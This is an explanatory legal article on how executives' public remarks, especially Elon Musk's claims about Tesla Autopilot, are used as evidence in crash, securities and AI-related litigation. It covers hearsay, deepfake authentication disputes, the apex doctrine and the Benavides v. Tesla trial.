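# Executives' Public Statements as Evidence in AI Liability and Regulatory Cases

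## How an executive's public words become evidence

Chief executives of technology companies talk about their products in interviews, at conferences, on investor calls and on social media. When the product is an automated system, much of what they say is about what it can already do, what it will do soon, or how dangerous it may become. In the United States, plaintiffs and regulators have used such remarks against companies in suits over fatal car crashes, suits by buyers and shareholders, and government cases over exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 and 2026, they began using executives' remarks against the laboratories that build the most capable AI models. Many of the court rulings so far concern the electric-car maker Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

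Little of the law here is new or specific to AI. Rules of evidence determine whether a jury may hear an executive's remark. What the remark can prove depends on the legal claim. It can prove quite different things in a suit by a driver who bought a car because of it than in a suit by a pedestrian who never heard it.

In early June 2016, Elon Musk said at the Code Conference, a technology event in California, that Tesla's Model S and Model X "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person. Right now." Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 after his Model X crashed, and Reuters reported in *Elon, or deepfake* that his family's lawyers cited the remark in their suit against Tesla. Tesla would not confirm that the recording of the remark was genuine, but Kristensen (2023), in *Elon Musk's 2016 statement on Tesla autopilot safety is not a deepfake*, found that the talk was broadcast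 live and that a Twitter user quoted Musk as he spoke.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

"Autonomously" was a strong word for those cars. A self-driving car would do all the driving without supervision, but Autopilot, the Tesla system at issue in most of the crash cases, only assists the driver. One feature keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and another keeps the car in its lane, while the driver remains responsible. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale of automation the industry uses, classes Autopilot as Level 2. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) that the driver of a Level 2 car must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road as if the system were off. The ruling came in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash in 2019.

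### Hearsay and the opposing party's statement

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. American courts generally exclude it because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the speaker in front of the jury. The drafters' notes in the US Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the factors jurors must judge in any witness.

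The hearsay ban does not protect a company from its own statements. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party's statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it as evidence. The rule also covers statements that the party adopted as its own, statements by a person whom the party authorized to speak on the subject, and statements that an agent or employee made "on a matter within the scope of that relationship" while it lasted. A chief executive who describes the company's product is both an authorized speaker and an employee talking about his job. If the plaintiff has sued the executive personally, his words can also be used against him as a party's own statements.

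It rarely helps a company that its executive was speaking off the cuff or from a personal account. Tesla in particular would struggle to call Musk's posts private. In a class action by buyers, the court observed that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and reaches consumers through its website, with support from channels that include Musk's Twitter account (Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

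Lawyers used to call such statements admissions. The rules committee dropped the term in 2011, according to the treatise section *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, because a statement can fall under the rule even if it admitted nothing and did not hurt the speaker when he made it. The rule therefore covers boasts as well as confessions. The speaker does not need first-hand knowledge either, so a company cannot keep out its chief executive's claim by arguing that he was repeating what an engineer told him. The justification for the rule is that a party can come to court and explain its own words, which has little to do with whether the statement is reliable.

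The rule helps only the opposing side, so Tesla's opponents can play the 2016 recording, but Tesla cannot use the same rule to play the jury a more cautious interview that Musk gave on another day. Tesla can still invoke Rule 106, which lets a party demand the rest of a statement when fairness requires it. The rest might help Tesla here. Kristensen quotes a live blog of the talk in which Musk says his claim holds especially "in traffic and on highways with no pedestrians."

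Often the plaintiff does not need Rule 801(d)(2). Huang's family wanted a jury to know that Musk had told people a Model X drove more safely than a person, not to believe that it did, and words offered for that purpose are not hearsay. The rule matters more when an executive has warned the public that his product is dangerous, since the plaintiff then wants the jury to take the words as true.

Executives who testify have a further reason to be careful. A witness's earlier statement that contradicted his testimony used to count as proof only if he had made it under oath, such as at a hearing or deposition. Otherwise the jury could use it only to decide whether to believe him. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended widening this exemption in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), and the US Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* set the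 change for December 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government explained in *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* that under the new text, all of a testifying witness's inconsistent statements can serve as proof. The change matters most for people who do not speak for the defendant, such as a rival company's chief executive. State courts, including the one that handled the Huang suit, apply their own rules of evidence, which generally contain a similar exception for an opponent's statements.

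### Relevance and unfair prejudice

A remark that the hearsay rule does not bar must also be relevant, which under Rules 401 and 402 means only that it has some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The judge may still exclude it under Rule 403 if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweigh its value as proof.

Most evidence passes both filters. The treatise section *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out that nearly all evidence harms somebody's case, and that a confession harms it most. Prejudice is unfair when it tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as dislike of the man on the recording. Companies usually raise the point in a motion in limine, a pretrial request that the judge admit or exclude particular evidence. In its *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, the Florida court in *Benavides*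 called exclusion under Rule 403 "an extraordinary remedy" and required the side seeking it to show that the evidence is "clearly inadmissible on all potential grounds." The same order excluded testimony that Musk had once hung up on the head of a federal safety board, because nobody could show why he had done it and the jury would have had to guess.

The 2016 remark would pass easily in a suit over a Model X that crashed on Autopilot soon afterwards, but would face stronger objections in a suit over a later model with different hardware. A mismatch of dates is not decisive, however. *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) concerned a 2014 Model S and statements that Musk made two years after that model year. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the statements could still plausibly mislead, because Tesla can change its cars' software over the air.

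### What a remark can prove

A plaintiff may offer the same sentence for several purposes, and the purpose determines whether the injured person needs to have heard it.

The simplest use of an executive's statement is to help show that the company made a false claim. In a private suit for misrepresentation, the injured person must have heard or read the claim and acted on it, which lawyers call reliance. Huang's family would have to show that the remark reached Huang and affected what he bought or how he drove. A person hit by the car would have no such claim in Florida. In *Benavides*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected a misrepresentation claim by an injured bystander and the estate of another, who had argued that the driver's reliance should be enough. Reliance is easier for shareholders to show, since they can often invoke a presumption that a public falsehood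 moved the share price, and regulators do not usually have to show that any particular person relied on the claim. All of them still have to prove that the claim was false. Besides the recording, that would take evidence of how often cars on Autopilot crashed in mid-2016, compared with human drivers on similar roads.

Nobody injured need have heard the remark when the issue is what ordinary consumers expected. Under the consumer expectations test, which Florida and other states use, a design is defective if the product does not "perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or foreseeable use. The standard is objective, so a chief executive's public claims bear on it even if the driver in the case knew nothing of them. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida reasoned in the same way about warnings. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger,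 but obviousness depends on what a reasonable person would think, and the court held it "irrelevant" whether the driver had personally known of Tesla's representations. (What the driver knew about the danger itself is a separate matter, and can defeat the claim.)

So the 2016 remark could help a plaintiff who had never heard of the Code Conference, though how much is less certain. One sentence at an industry event shapes few people's expectations, and a jury would want evidence that the press or Musk had repeated it.

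To prove that the company knew of a danger, a plaintiff would much rather have an executive's warning than a boast. An executive who tells an interviewer that his system could kill people gives direct evidence of knowledge, regardless of the audience. Musk's 2016 remark contains no such warning, so it is useful only alongside proof of what Tesla's management knew when he spoke. Joshua Brown had died in Florida less than four weeks earlier while his Model S was on Autopilot. In proving knowledge, what Musk had learned about that crash before he went on stage would matter more than anything he said there.

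A defendant's knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish and deter. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which means a "conscious disregard or indifference" to life or safety. In *Benavides*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury consider punitive damages based on public statements that arguably misrepresented Autopilot's limits, together with a federal agency's safety recommendations. The statements could count as evidence even if the injured person had never heard them.

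Securities fraud requires proof of a state of mind called scienter, which is an intent to deceive or severe recklessness about the truth. A private plaintiff must also prove reliance on the claim. If Musk believed in June 2016 that his cars drove better than people, and had some basis for the belief, he did not commit fraud even if he was wrong. The recording shows that he made the claim without qualification, but evidence of what he believed has to come from other sources, such as test results, internal messages or engineers' testimony. Hawkins (2024), a transportation journalist, reported on an investors' suit that failed partly for lack of scienter. The judge found that the investors had not shown "deliberate recklessness" behind Musk's claims that Tesla's technology could drive more safely than humans.

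A manufacturer is also responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of its product, including careless ones. The remark is strong evidence that a use was foreseeable, and again the injured person need not have heard it. A company whose chief executive tells the public that its cars already drive better than people would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an owner looking away from the road. Tesla responds that it told owners the opposite, and its manual for the 2019 Model S does instruct drivers to watch the road at all times and never to depend on the system to slow the car. A jury would have to decide which message drivers were more likely to act on.

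### Doctrines that blunt a remark

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as calling a car the most exciting on the road, and the law does not treat it as a factual claim. The 2016 remark looks more like a factual claim because it names two models, compares their safety with that of human drivers, which can be measured, and says "right now." But judges have disagreed over such statements. In the investors' suit that Hawkins described, the judge called many of Musk's claims about self-driving "corporate puffery." In *Mendoza*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a misrepresentation claim proceed on two of his other 2016 remarks, that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver and that self-driving was "basically a solved problem." The audience may explain part of the difference, since courts tend to expect investors to discount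 a chief executive's enthusiasm more than car buyers do.

Predictions and plans get more legal protection than claims about the present. In the same 2016 talk, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Elon Musk* (2016), Musk said he thought complete autonomy was less than two years away. Securities law shields many such "forward-looking statements", and ordinary fraud law by default does not treat a wrong forecast as a lie. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that a forecast can support a fraud claim when the speaker presents himself as specially qualified and the listener may reasonably depend on his superior knowledge, and that the head of a major car company plausibly fits that description. The remark about the Model S and Model X is more useful to a plaintiff than the bolder forecast because the words "right now" make it a claim about the present,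 so the plaintiff does not need this argument.

Opinions get similar latitude. "I think" and "probably" mark a statement as a belief, and a sincere belief is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Speakers lose that protection if they do not hold the opinion or if they know facts that make it baseless. Musk used neither phrase when he spoke about the two models. Tesla could still argue that any comparison between software and human drivers involves so much judgment that listeners would have understood it as his opinion.

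Reliance becomes harder to prove when an executive has made public statements over many years. California courts sometimes excuse plaintiffs from identifying the exact statement they relied on if a long advertising campaign carried a consistent message. The judge in *Mendoza* doubted that Tesla's campaign met that standard. He wrote that proof that Autopilot was much less effective than Tesla represented would show that Musk's 2016 "probably better" statement was false, but not necessarily that a 2020 statement about Tesla's safety statistics was. He therefore required evidence that the owner had relied on each statement the plaintiffs meant to use, except the name Autopilot.

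The plaintiff must also prove causation, meaning that the defect or the falsehood contributed to the harm. According to Reuters, Tesla contended that Huang was playing a video game on his phone and disregarded the car's warnings. If true, that would weaken the link between the remark and the crash but not necessarily break it, since a driver may play a game at the wheel because he trusts the car. Florida law, for example, allows an injury to have several legal causes if each was substantial.

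### How far each kind of record has tested the facts

The same quotation can appear in a complaint, a judge's ruling and a settlement, but these documents differ greatly in what they establish. A complaint is the plaintiff's account, written by lawyers before anyone has tested it, and it proves nothing against the company. It can be used against the plaintiff, because courts generally treat a pleading as an admission by the party that filed it, as the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted in *Benavides*.

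At the pleading stage, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. *Mendoza*, a ruling at this stage, establishes that remarks like "basically a solved problem" can support a misrepresentation claim in California. The court did not decide whether the remark was false or whether the car's owner ever heard it. Similarly, a judge who dismisses a complaint at this stage has not found that the executive told the truth.

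Summary judgment usually comes after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. The judge now looks at evidence, but reads it in the light most favorable to the side resisting the motion, may not weigh anyone's credibility, and ends a claim only if no reasonable jury could find for that side. If a company loses its motion, the claim can go to trial, but the company has not been found liable. Occasionally the plaintiff wins part of the case at this stage. Shearman & Sterling's *Northern District Of California Grants In Part Summary Judgment In Securities Fraud* describes an April 2022 order in an investors' suit over Musk's Twitter posts about taking Tesla private. The judge treated the posts as false before the trial began, but the investors still had to prove the other parts of their claim, and the jury found for Musk the following year.

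A verdict follows live testimony and cross-examination, normally the hardest test a disputed fact gets. But jurors answer the questions on a form without giving reasons, so it is difficult to tell how much a particular remark influenced them. The losing side may then argue that jurors should never have heard the remark, as Tesla did after the *Benavides* trial with Musk's statements.

When an agency decides a case after a hearing, a judge or hearing officer takes evidence and writes findings with reasons. Those findings can show more clearly than a verdict which statements misled people and why, although the agency may not have had to prove that anyone was harmed. A consent order is a settlement in which the company accepts binding terms, usually without an admission. It records those terms and the agency's allegations, but no court makes findings on the facts. Rule 408 generally bars a plaintiff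 from using a defendant's settlement with someone else to prove liability, so a crash victim or investor who sues over the same public claims has to prove independently that they were false.

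## Getting the words into court and the executive under oath

A plaintiff who wants a jury to hear an executive's recorded remark must first show that the recording is genuine, which lawyers call authentication. The threshold is low because Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine, and California's rule is much the same. Someone who was in the room can vouch for it, or the company can concede that it is genuine. Plaintiffs often want a deposition too, in which their lawyers question the executive under oath before trial. They can generally play a company officer's deposition to the jury even if the officer never comes to court. The parties in *Huang v. Tesla*, in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, had a long dispute over both authentication and a deposition.

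### The recordings in Huang v. Tesla

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang was driving to work on Autopilot when his Model X left the highway and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Settles Over Fatal Autopilot Crash on Eve of Trial* (2024), federal investigators found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. His family, who sued in 2019, stressed that the investigators had also found that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations and monitored Huang's attention poorly.

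In August 2022, the family's lawyers sent Tesla requests for admission, which ask the other side to concede facts so that nobody has to prove them at trial. They asked Tesla to concede that Musk had said what he appeared to say in various recordings, including the one from the 2016 Code Conference. Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny this, and that it had no obligation to authenticate its chief executive's media statements.

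The family asked the court to compel better answers. In their motion, which Tesla's lawyer later attached to the *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Motion*, they argued that Musk had directed Autopilot's development, tested early versions himself and acted as its spokesman. They quoted a 2016 blog post in which he wrote that, with a new use of radar, the car should almost always brake correctly "even if a UFO were to land on the freeway," and argued that such claims had shaped what buyers expected of the car. They cited California's rule on authorized speakers, so hearsay was unlikely to be the main obstacle.

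In February 2023, the court barred a deposition of Musk for the time being, but told Tesla to look further into whether the recordings were genuine and indicated that this meant asking Musk. It also ordered Tesla to say what facts supported a claim Musk had made to the CBS journalist Gayle King. Tesla cited regulators' statements and crash studies, and the family complained that some of this material was not about Tesla or Autopilot.

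Tesla then sent Musk the quotations and links to the recordings. McCarthy (2023), the company's deputy general counsel, swore in *Declaration of Ryan A. McCarthy in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Opposition* that Musk had no notes or recordings of his own and "could not specifically recall all of the details." McCarthy did not swear that Musk had forgotten the interviews or denied any of the remarks.

Tesla's other argument concerned deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings made with AI. In its brief of April 20, Tesla (2023) argued that Musk was a frequent target, citing a fake TED Talk in which he seemed to discuss cryptocurrency. The company reasoned that people who could fake whole interviews could also fake a few words in a real one. But Tesla had already told the family that it "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated." It was therefore claiming only that it could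 not vouch for files from an unknown source, not that any particular recording was fake.

Tesla had a better point when it said the family could have gone to the interviewers or other witnesses. The family's lawyers had tracked down and questioned a Tesla owner who filmed himself trying to replicate the crash, and Tesla asked why they had not made the same effort here. It also denied some requests because the family had misquoted the recordings.

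### The tentative order and the final one

In a tentative order of April 26, 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling." She wrote that under Tesla's reasoning, Musk and others like him "can simply say whatever they like in the public domain" and then use the possibility of a deepfake to avoid owning their words. She was "unwilling to set such a precedent," according to Michigan Public's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes*. Her order allowed a deposition of up to three hours. California judges often issue tentative orders before a hearing, and Reuters noted that they almost always finalize them with few major changes.

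At the hearing the next day, Pennypacker limited what the family's lawyers could ask Musk. Nayak and O'Kane (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could* that they could ask whether he was the man in the recordings, but not about the substance of what he said, and that he could testify by video from Texas. "This is not a free for all to ask about everything," Pennypacker told them. She rejected Tesla's offer of written answers because the family had already tried to get them without success. Tesla's lawyer said the company had not meant to suggest that the videos were deepfakes, and had raised the issue because deepfakes exist.

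The family had also asked the judge to impose severe sanctions by ruling that the consumer expectations test applied and that Autopilot was defective under it, which would have decided much of the case without a trial. Tesla objected that California reserves the test for products that ordinary users can judge from everyday experience, and that a chief executive's public statements have no bearing on it. Pennypacker refused the sanctions, writing that Tesla had made efforts to respond and that in some cases the plaintiffs "simply do not like the answers received." So although she criticized the deepfake argument, she did not find that Tesla had abused the process.

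She entered the final order on April 28. It limited the deposition to whether Musk had attended the events and made the statements listed in the family's requests. It also required the family to tell Tesla by May 12 where they had found the recordings, which they had previously refused to do.

That second requirement largely resolved the dispute about authenticity. The family supplied web addresses for all but one recording, whose source they would disclose only to the judge. Tesla could now compare the files with the originals online, and on May 26 it served new answers that it said directly admitted or denied the requests. In its June application, Tesla (2023) argued that the family no longer needed the deposition, which they had scheduled for June 9, and asked the judge to cancel it.

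Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, so no jury decided whether Musk's claims were false or whether they affected how Huang drove. The court documents did not disclose the sum, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Pennypacker's reasoning may persuade other judges, but a trial judge's order about pretrial evidence does not bind them.

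### The apex doctrine

Chief executives can often avoid depositions. Under the apex doctrine, a court protects a company's most senior executives from questioning when others can supply the same facts. Otherwise a plaintiff could demand to depose the chief executive in every lawsuit, partly to push the company into settling.

Florida wrote the doctrine into its rules of civil procedure in 2021. The executive must first file a sworn statement explaining that he has no "unique, personal knowledge" of the issues, and Holland & Knight (2024) noted that merely repeating the rule's wording is not enough. The judge must then block the deposition unless the plaintiff shows that he has exhausted other ways of getting the information, that they were inadequate, and that the executive has unique knowledge.

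A Florida appeals court applied the rule to Musk in January 2024, in a decision attached to Richardson and Rockenbach's *Notice to Invoke Discretionary Jurisdiction of the Supreme Court of Florida* (2024). The case concerned a speed limiter, not Autopilot. An 18-year-old had crashed a Model S at 116 miles per hour after, according to the complaint, a Tesla technician removed the limiter. Musk called the driver's father to offer condolences, and the father recalled him saying something like "perhaps we should not have removed the limiter." Musk swore twice that he did not remember saying anything about the limiter, and the court held that a deposition would only harass Tesla and take him away from his work.

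The result is awkward for the plaintiff because only two people were on the call, and one of them, Musk, said he could not remember. A lawyer questioning him in person might have tested that answer in ways that written questions cannot. Musk did at least answer under oath himself, whereas in *Huang* Tesla relied on its lawyer's account of what Musk had told the company.

Tesla also kept Musk from testifying in *Banner v. Tesla*, a Florida suit over a fatal Autopilot crash. The family's lawyers wanted to ask him why Tesla had allowed the technology on the road despite warnings, and argued that none of the engineers they had questioned could explain that decision. According to Transport Topics' *Musk Spared From Testifying in Tesla Autopilot Crash Suit*, the judge found that Musk had no unique personal knowledge of the issues. Pennypacker allowed a much narrower question, whether Musk was the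 man in the recordings, and only after written requests had failed.

California's version of the doctrine comes from court decisions and leaves more to the judge. In an unrelated case before the Santa Barbara County Superior Court, lawyers for a former executive argued that the other side must exhaust less intrusive methods and make a "colorable showing" that the executive has uniquely important information. The Huang family might well have lost under Florida's stricter rule, because Musk was not the only person who knew whether he had said the words. Interviewers and audiences knew too.

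### The liar's dividend and the proposed federal rules

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the advantage that deepfakes give people who want to deny real recordings. False denials become more believable as the public learns how easy it is to fake a recording. Michigan Public reported that two defendants charged over the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol suggested that AI could have created or altered video of them, and that both were found guilty. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies deepfakes in court, described such arguments as "Hail Mary passes" that had not succeeded so far. She expected courts to see more false claims that real evidence is fake than attempts to introduce fake evidence.

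Even when a deepfake argument fails, it can burden the other side. Pfefferkorn warned that jurors may come to expect technical proof that a recording is genuine, which a plaintiff without money for experts could struggle to provide. In *Huang*, about nine months passed between the family's requests and Tesla's direct answers. The deepfake argument does not explain all of that delay, because the family could have given Tesla the web addresses much earlier.

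The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted Rule 901(c) to address deepfakes, but had not advanced it as of its May 2026 meeting. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would first require the party challenging a recording to make a threshold showing that somebody had used AI to fabricate it. The party offering the recording would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than Rule 901 now sets. Tesla's argument in *Huang* would probably have failed at the first step, because Tesla showed that deepfakes of Musk existed but offered no evidence that anyone had tampered with these recordings.

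Few cases have tested the need for such a rule. In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness cited a November 2025 memorandum that found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. An AI system's analysis offered without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. The rule would not normally cover a recording of an executive, but it could cover the output of software meant to detect whether the recording is fake. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 and received mixed responses. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the committee's chair, wrote that the committee had revised the text but was not yet recommending action, and would study the rule further together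 with the deepfake problem.

Neither proposal is in force in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the two rules are necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The Standing Committee, which must approve a draft before the public can comment, next meets on January 5, 2027. Until the rules change, federal judges will decide disputes over alleged deepfakes under the existing Rule 901.

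### Earlier statements at trial and Musk v. OpenAI

When an executive testifies at trial, the opposing lawyer can confront him with what he said earlier and ask him to explain any contradiction. The jury may believe him less as a result.

*Musk v. OpenAI* went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were both parties, so each side could offer the other man's public statements as evidence.

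The case concerned OpenAI's mission and corporate structure, not the behavior of its AI models. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million. He accused Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors would have considered whether the co-founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him if the case had gone further.

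On May 18, after three weeks of trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, without reaching the merits of his claims. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), he had three years to bring the case and filed it in 2024, but the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

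On a question like this, a plaintiff's public remarks can matter even if nobody disputes his sincerity. If Musk had complained publicly about OpenAI's commercial plans more than three years before he sued, the complaint would have been evidence that he already knew of them. The verdict does not show how much weight the jurors gave any particular statement, and it did not settle whether Altman or Musk had told the truth about OpenAI's mission.

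## A full trial: Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the Huang case, which settled before a jury could hear Musk's remarks, *Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict in federal court in Miami. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear Musk's public statements even though there was no evidence that the driver had heard them. Tesla says she later ruled that the statements could not support punitive damages, which make up most of what the company owes.

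### The crash and the driver

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in the dark on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The road has two lanes and little lighting, and people often walk along it or stop beside it. In its manual, Tesla told owners to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee turn it on here.

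On a road like this, Autopilot's cruise control held the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode the cruise control, but the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, it did not warn him about any of them or brake. It ran through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

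Much of what McGee said afterwards helped Tesla. He told the 911 operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely, and that the car would not stop at stop signs. He agreed that if he had been watching the road, he could have clearly seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. In three months of owning the car, he had also collected 23 "strikeouts", which lock an inattentive driver out of Autopilot. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on.

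But McGee also expected the car to do things it could not. He testified that if a parked car was in the way, he thought his own car "would stop and not hit it." This is consistent with what he said about stop signs, since a driver may know that his car ignores them and still trust it not to hit things. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, who had sued separately before the court combined their cases, argued that Tesla had encouraged this kind of trust.

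It was harder to show that Musk had influenced McGee. McGee said his beliefs about Autopilot came from information about the car and from videos he had probably watched online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. The court found no evidence that he had heard or read any of Musk's statements about the 2019 Model S, and McGee did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car.

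### The summary judgment order

In the order entered on June 26, 2025, Bloom described two public claims about Tesla's technology. In a commercial known as the "Paint it Black" video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. The other claim came from a 2017 TED talk, about two years before McGee's crash, in which Musk predicted that in about two years Tesla owners could sleep while their cars drove themselves.

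Bloom ruled for Tesla on negligent misrepresentation because nobody hurt in the crash had relied on such claims. She also rejected a claim that Tesla had built the car incorrectly. The claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned of its limits went to trial. Both depend on what an ordinary consumer would expect or understand, so the plaintiffs could use Musk's statements without connecting them to McGee.

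One issue in the failure-to-warn claim was whether the danger was obvious, which depends on how one describes it. Tesla described it as speeding through a stop sign in the dark while feeling around for a phone, which every driver knows is dangerous. The plaintiffs focused on the danger of trusting Autopilot to avoid an obstacle when it might not. That danger is less obvious, and a chief executive's praise for the system can obscure it further.

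Bloom used an objective test of obviousness, which suits warnings because a manufacturer writes them for all its customers and cannot know which of them have watched a particular interview. The test does not always favor the plaintiff, because a reasonable driver would also have seen the instruction to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, which appeared whenever he turned on Autosteer.

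Tesla also asked Bloom to rule out punitive damages, citing *Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court had recently rejected them in a similar Autopilot case. Bloom refused, relying partly on the public statements and partly on federal safety recommendations. So at this stage she treated Musk's words as possible evidence of Tesla's blameworthiness as well as of what consumers expected.

### Why the jury could hear Musk

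Four days later, Bloom ruled on the parties' motions in limine. Tesla wanted to exclude Musk's statements as irrelevant and unfairly prejudicial, arguing that he had been talking about the fully self-driving cars the company hoped to build. This argument had some factual support, since McGee's Autopilot package lacked the hardware that would have let later software make the car self-driving.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida nevertheless admitted the statements because Musk "appears to be discussing Autopilot generally." Judge Bloom added that Tesla was regularly updating Autopilot. A consumer who heard Musk praise the technology would have had trouble telling which abilities the cars already had and which would come in a later update, let alone which hardware package each one needed.

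As an exception, she let Tesla object at trial to any statement that was clearly a prediction or an aspiration, or that clearly applied only to fully self-driving cars. The TED talk seems to fit because Musk gave a date about two years away, but a general boast about Autopilot's safety does not. Tesla had to object to remarks individually, and a remark that mixed claims about the present and the future would probably be admitted.

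Bloom treated the "Paint it Black" video the same way. Tesla argued that the video showed capabilities the company hoped to achieve, but she found that Tesla had not established that viewers would realize this. A blog post published with the video may have made the point, but consumers could watch the video without reading the post. It did not matter whether McGee had watched the video. A company that qualifies a bold claim elsewhere therefore risks having a court judge the claim without the qualification.

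The plaintiffs also wanted to call as a witness Robert Sumwalt, the official Musk had hung up on. Sumwalt was a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends safety measures. The plaintiffs wanted the jury to infer from the phone call that Musk or Tesla had contempt for safety regulators. Musk's statements about Autopilot conveyed information about the product to consumers regardless of his motives, but the phone call mattered only if the jury inferred a motive from it, and Bloom excluded it as irrelevant.

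Sumwalt would also have testified that Tesla was the only carmaker that failed to respond to an NTSB recommendation. Bloom excluded this too, but for a different reason, which was that federal regulations restrict what former NTSB employees can say in court. Tesla did not dispute the fact, and she noted that the plaintiffs could prove it by questioning a Tesla representative or by agreeing on it with the company.

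The plaintiffs lost another motion about the public's understanding of Autopilot. They wanted to stop Tesla from telling the jury that its cars were Level 2 and that the driver was therefore responsible. They argued that Tesla did not use that term in its advertising. Bloom saw no unfair prejudice, since both sides' experts used the classification. Tesla could therefore answer Musk's broad claims with the industry's narrower description of the same technology.

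### Musk's words at trial

The most detailed account of how the plaintiffs used the statements at trial comes from Tesla's motion of August 29, which asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages (Tesla, 2025). Tesla filed the motion before the final transcripts were ready, so it paraphrased the plaintiffs' closing argument without citing pages. The motion is therefore better evidence of what Tesla objected to than of exactly what the jury heard.

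According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyers began their closing argument with Musk. They told the jury they had talked about him so much because his words were Tesla's words and Tesla's choices. They accused the company of promising functions that did not exist, and said Musk had promoted Autopilot as the safest system on earth even though he knew drivers were misusing it. They urged the jury to award punitive damages as a wake-up call, so that Tesla would choose its words more carefully.

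Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had ignored the limit Bloom set before trial "again and again" by introducing predictions about complete autonomy. If so, the limit did not keep out all the statements it was meant to exclude. Tesla's accusation is hard to assess because its motion does not list the remarks individually. The limit plainly excludes a remark such as "our cars will soon drive themselves", but a claim that the cars already have what they need to drive themselves is about the present as well as the future.

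The statements had to support the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have included three features. The first was geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from activating Autopilot on unsuitable roads like this one. The second was a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, instead of a system that only checked for hands on the wheel. The third was automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

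Tesla replied that Musk had never said its cars had any of these features. He had even cautioned that Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights or stop signs. But the consumer expectations test is about how safely a product performs, and consumers need not know how the manufacturer might achieve that safety. A buyer may expect a car to avoid a parked Tahoe without having a view on cameras or geofencing. The warning about stop signs also helps Tesla only a little, because McGee already knew that Autopilot did not respond to them, and his mistaken belief was about parked cars.

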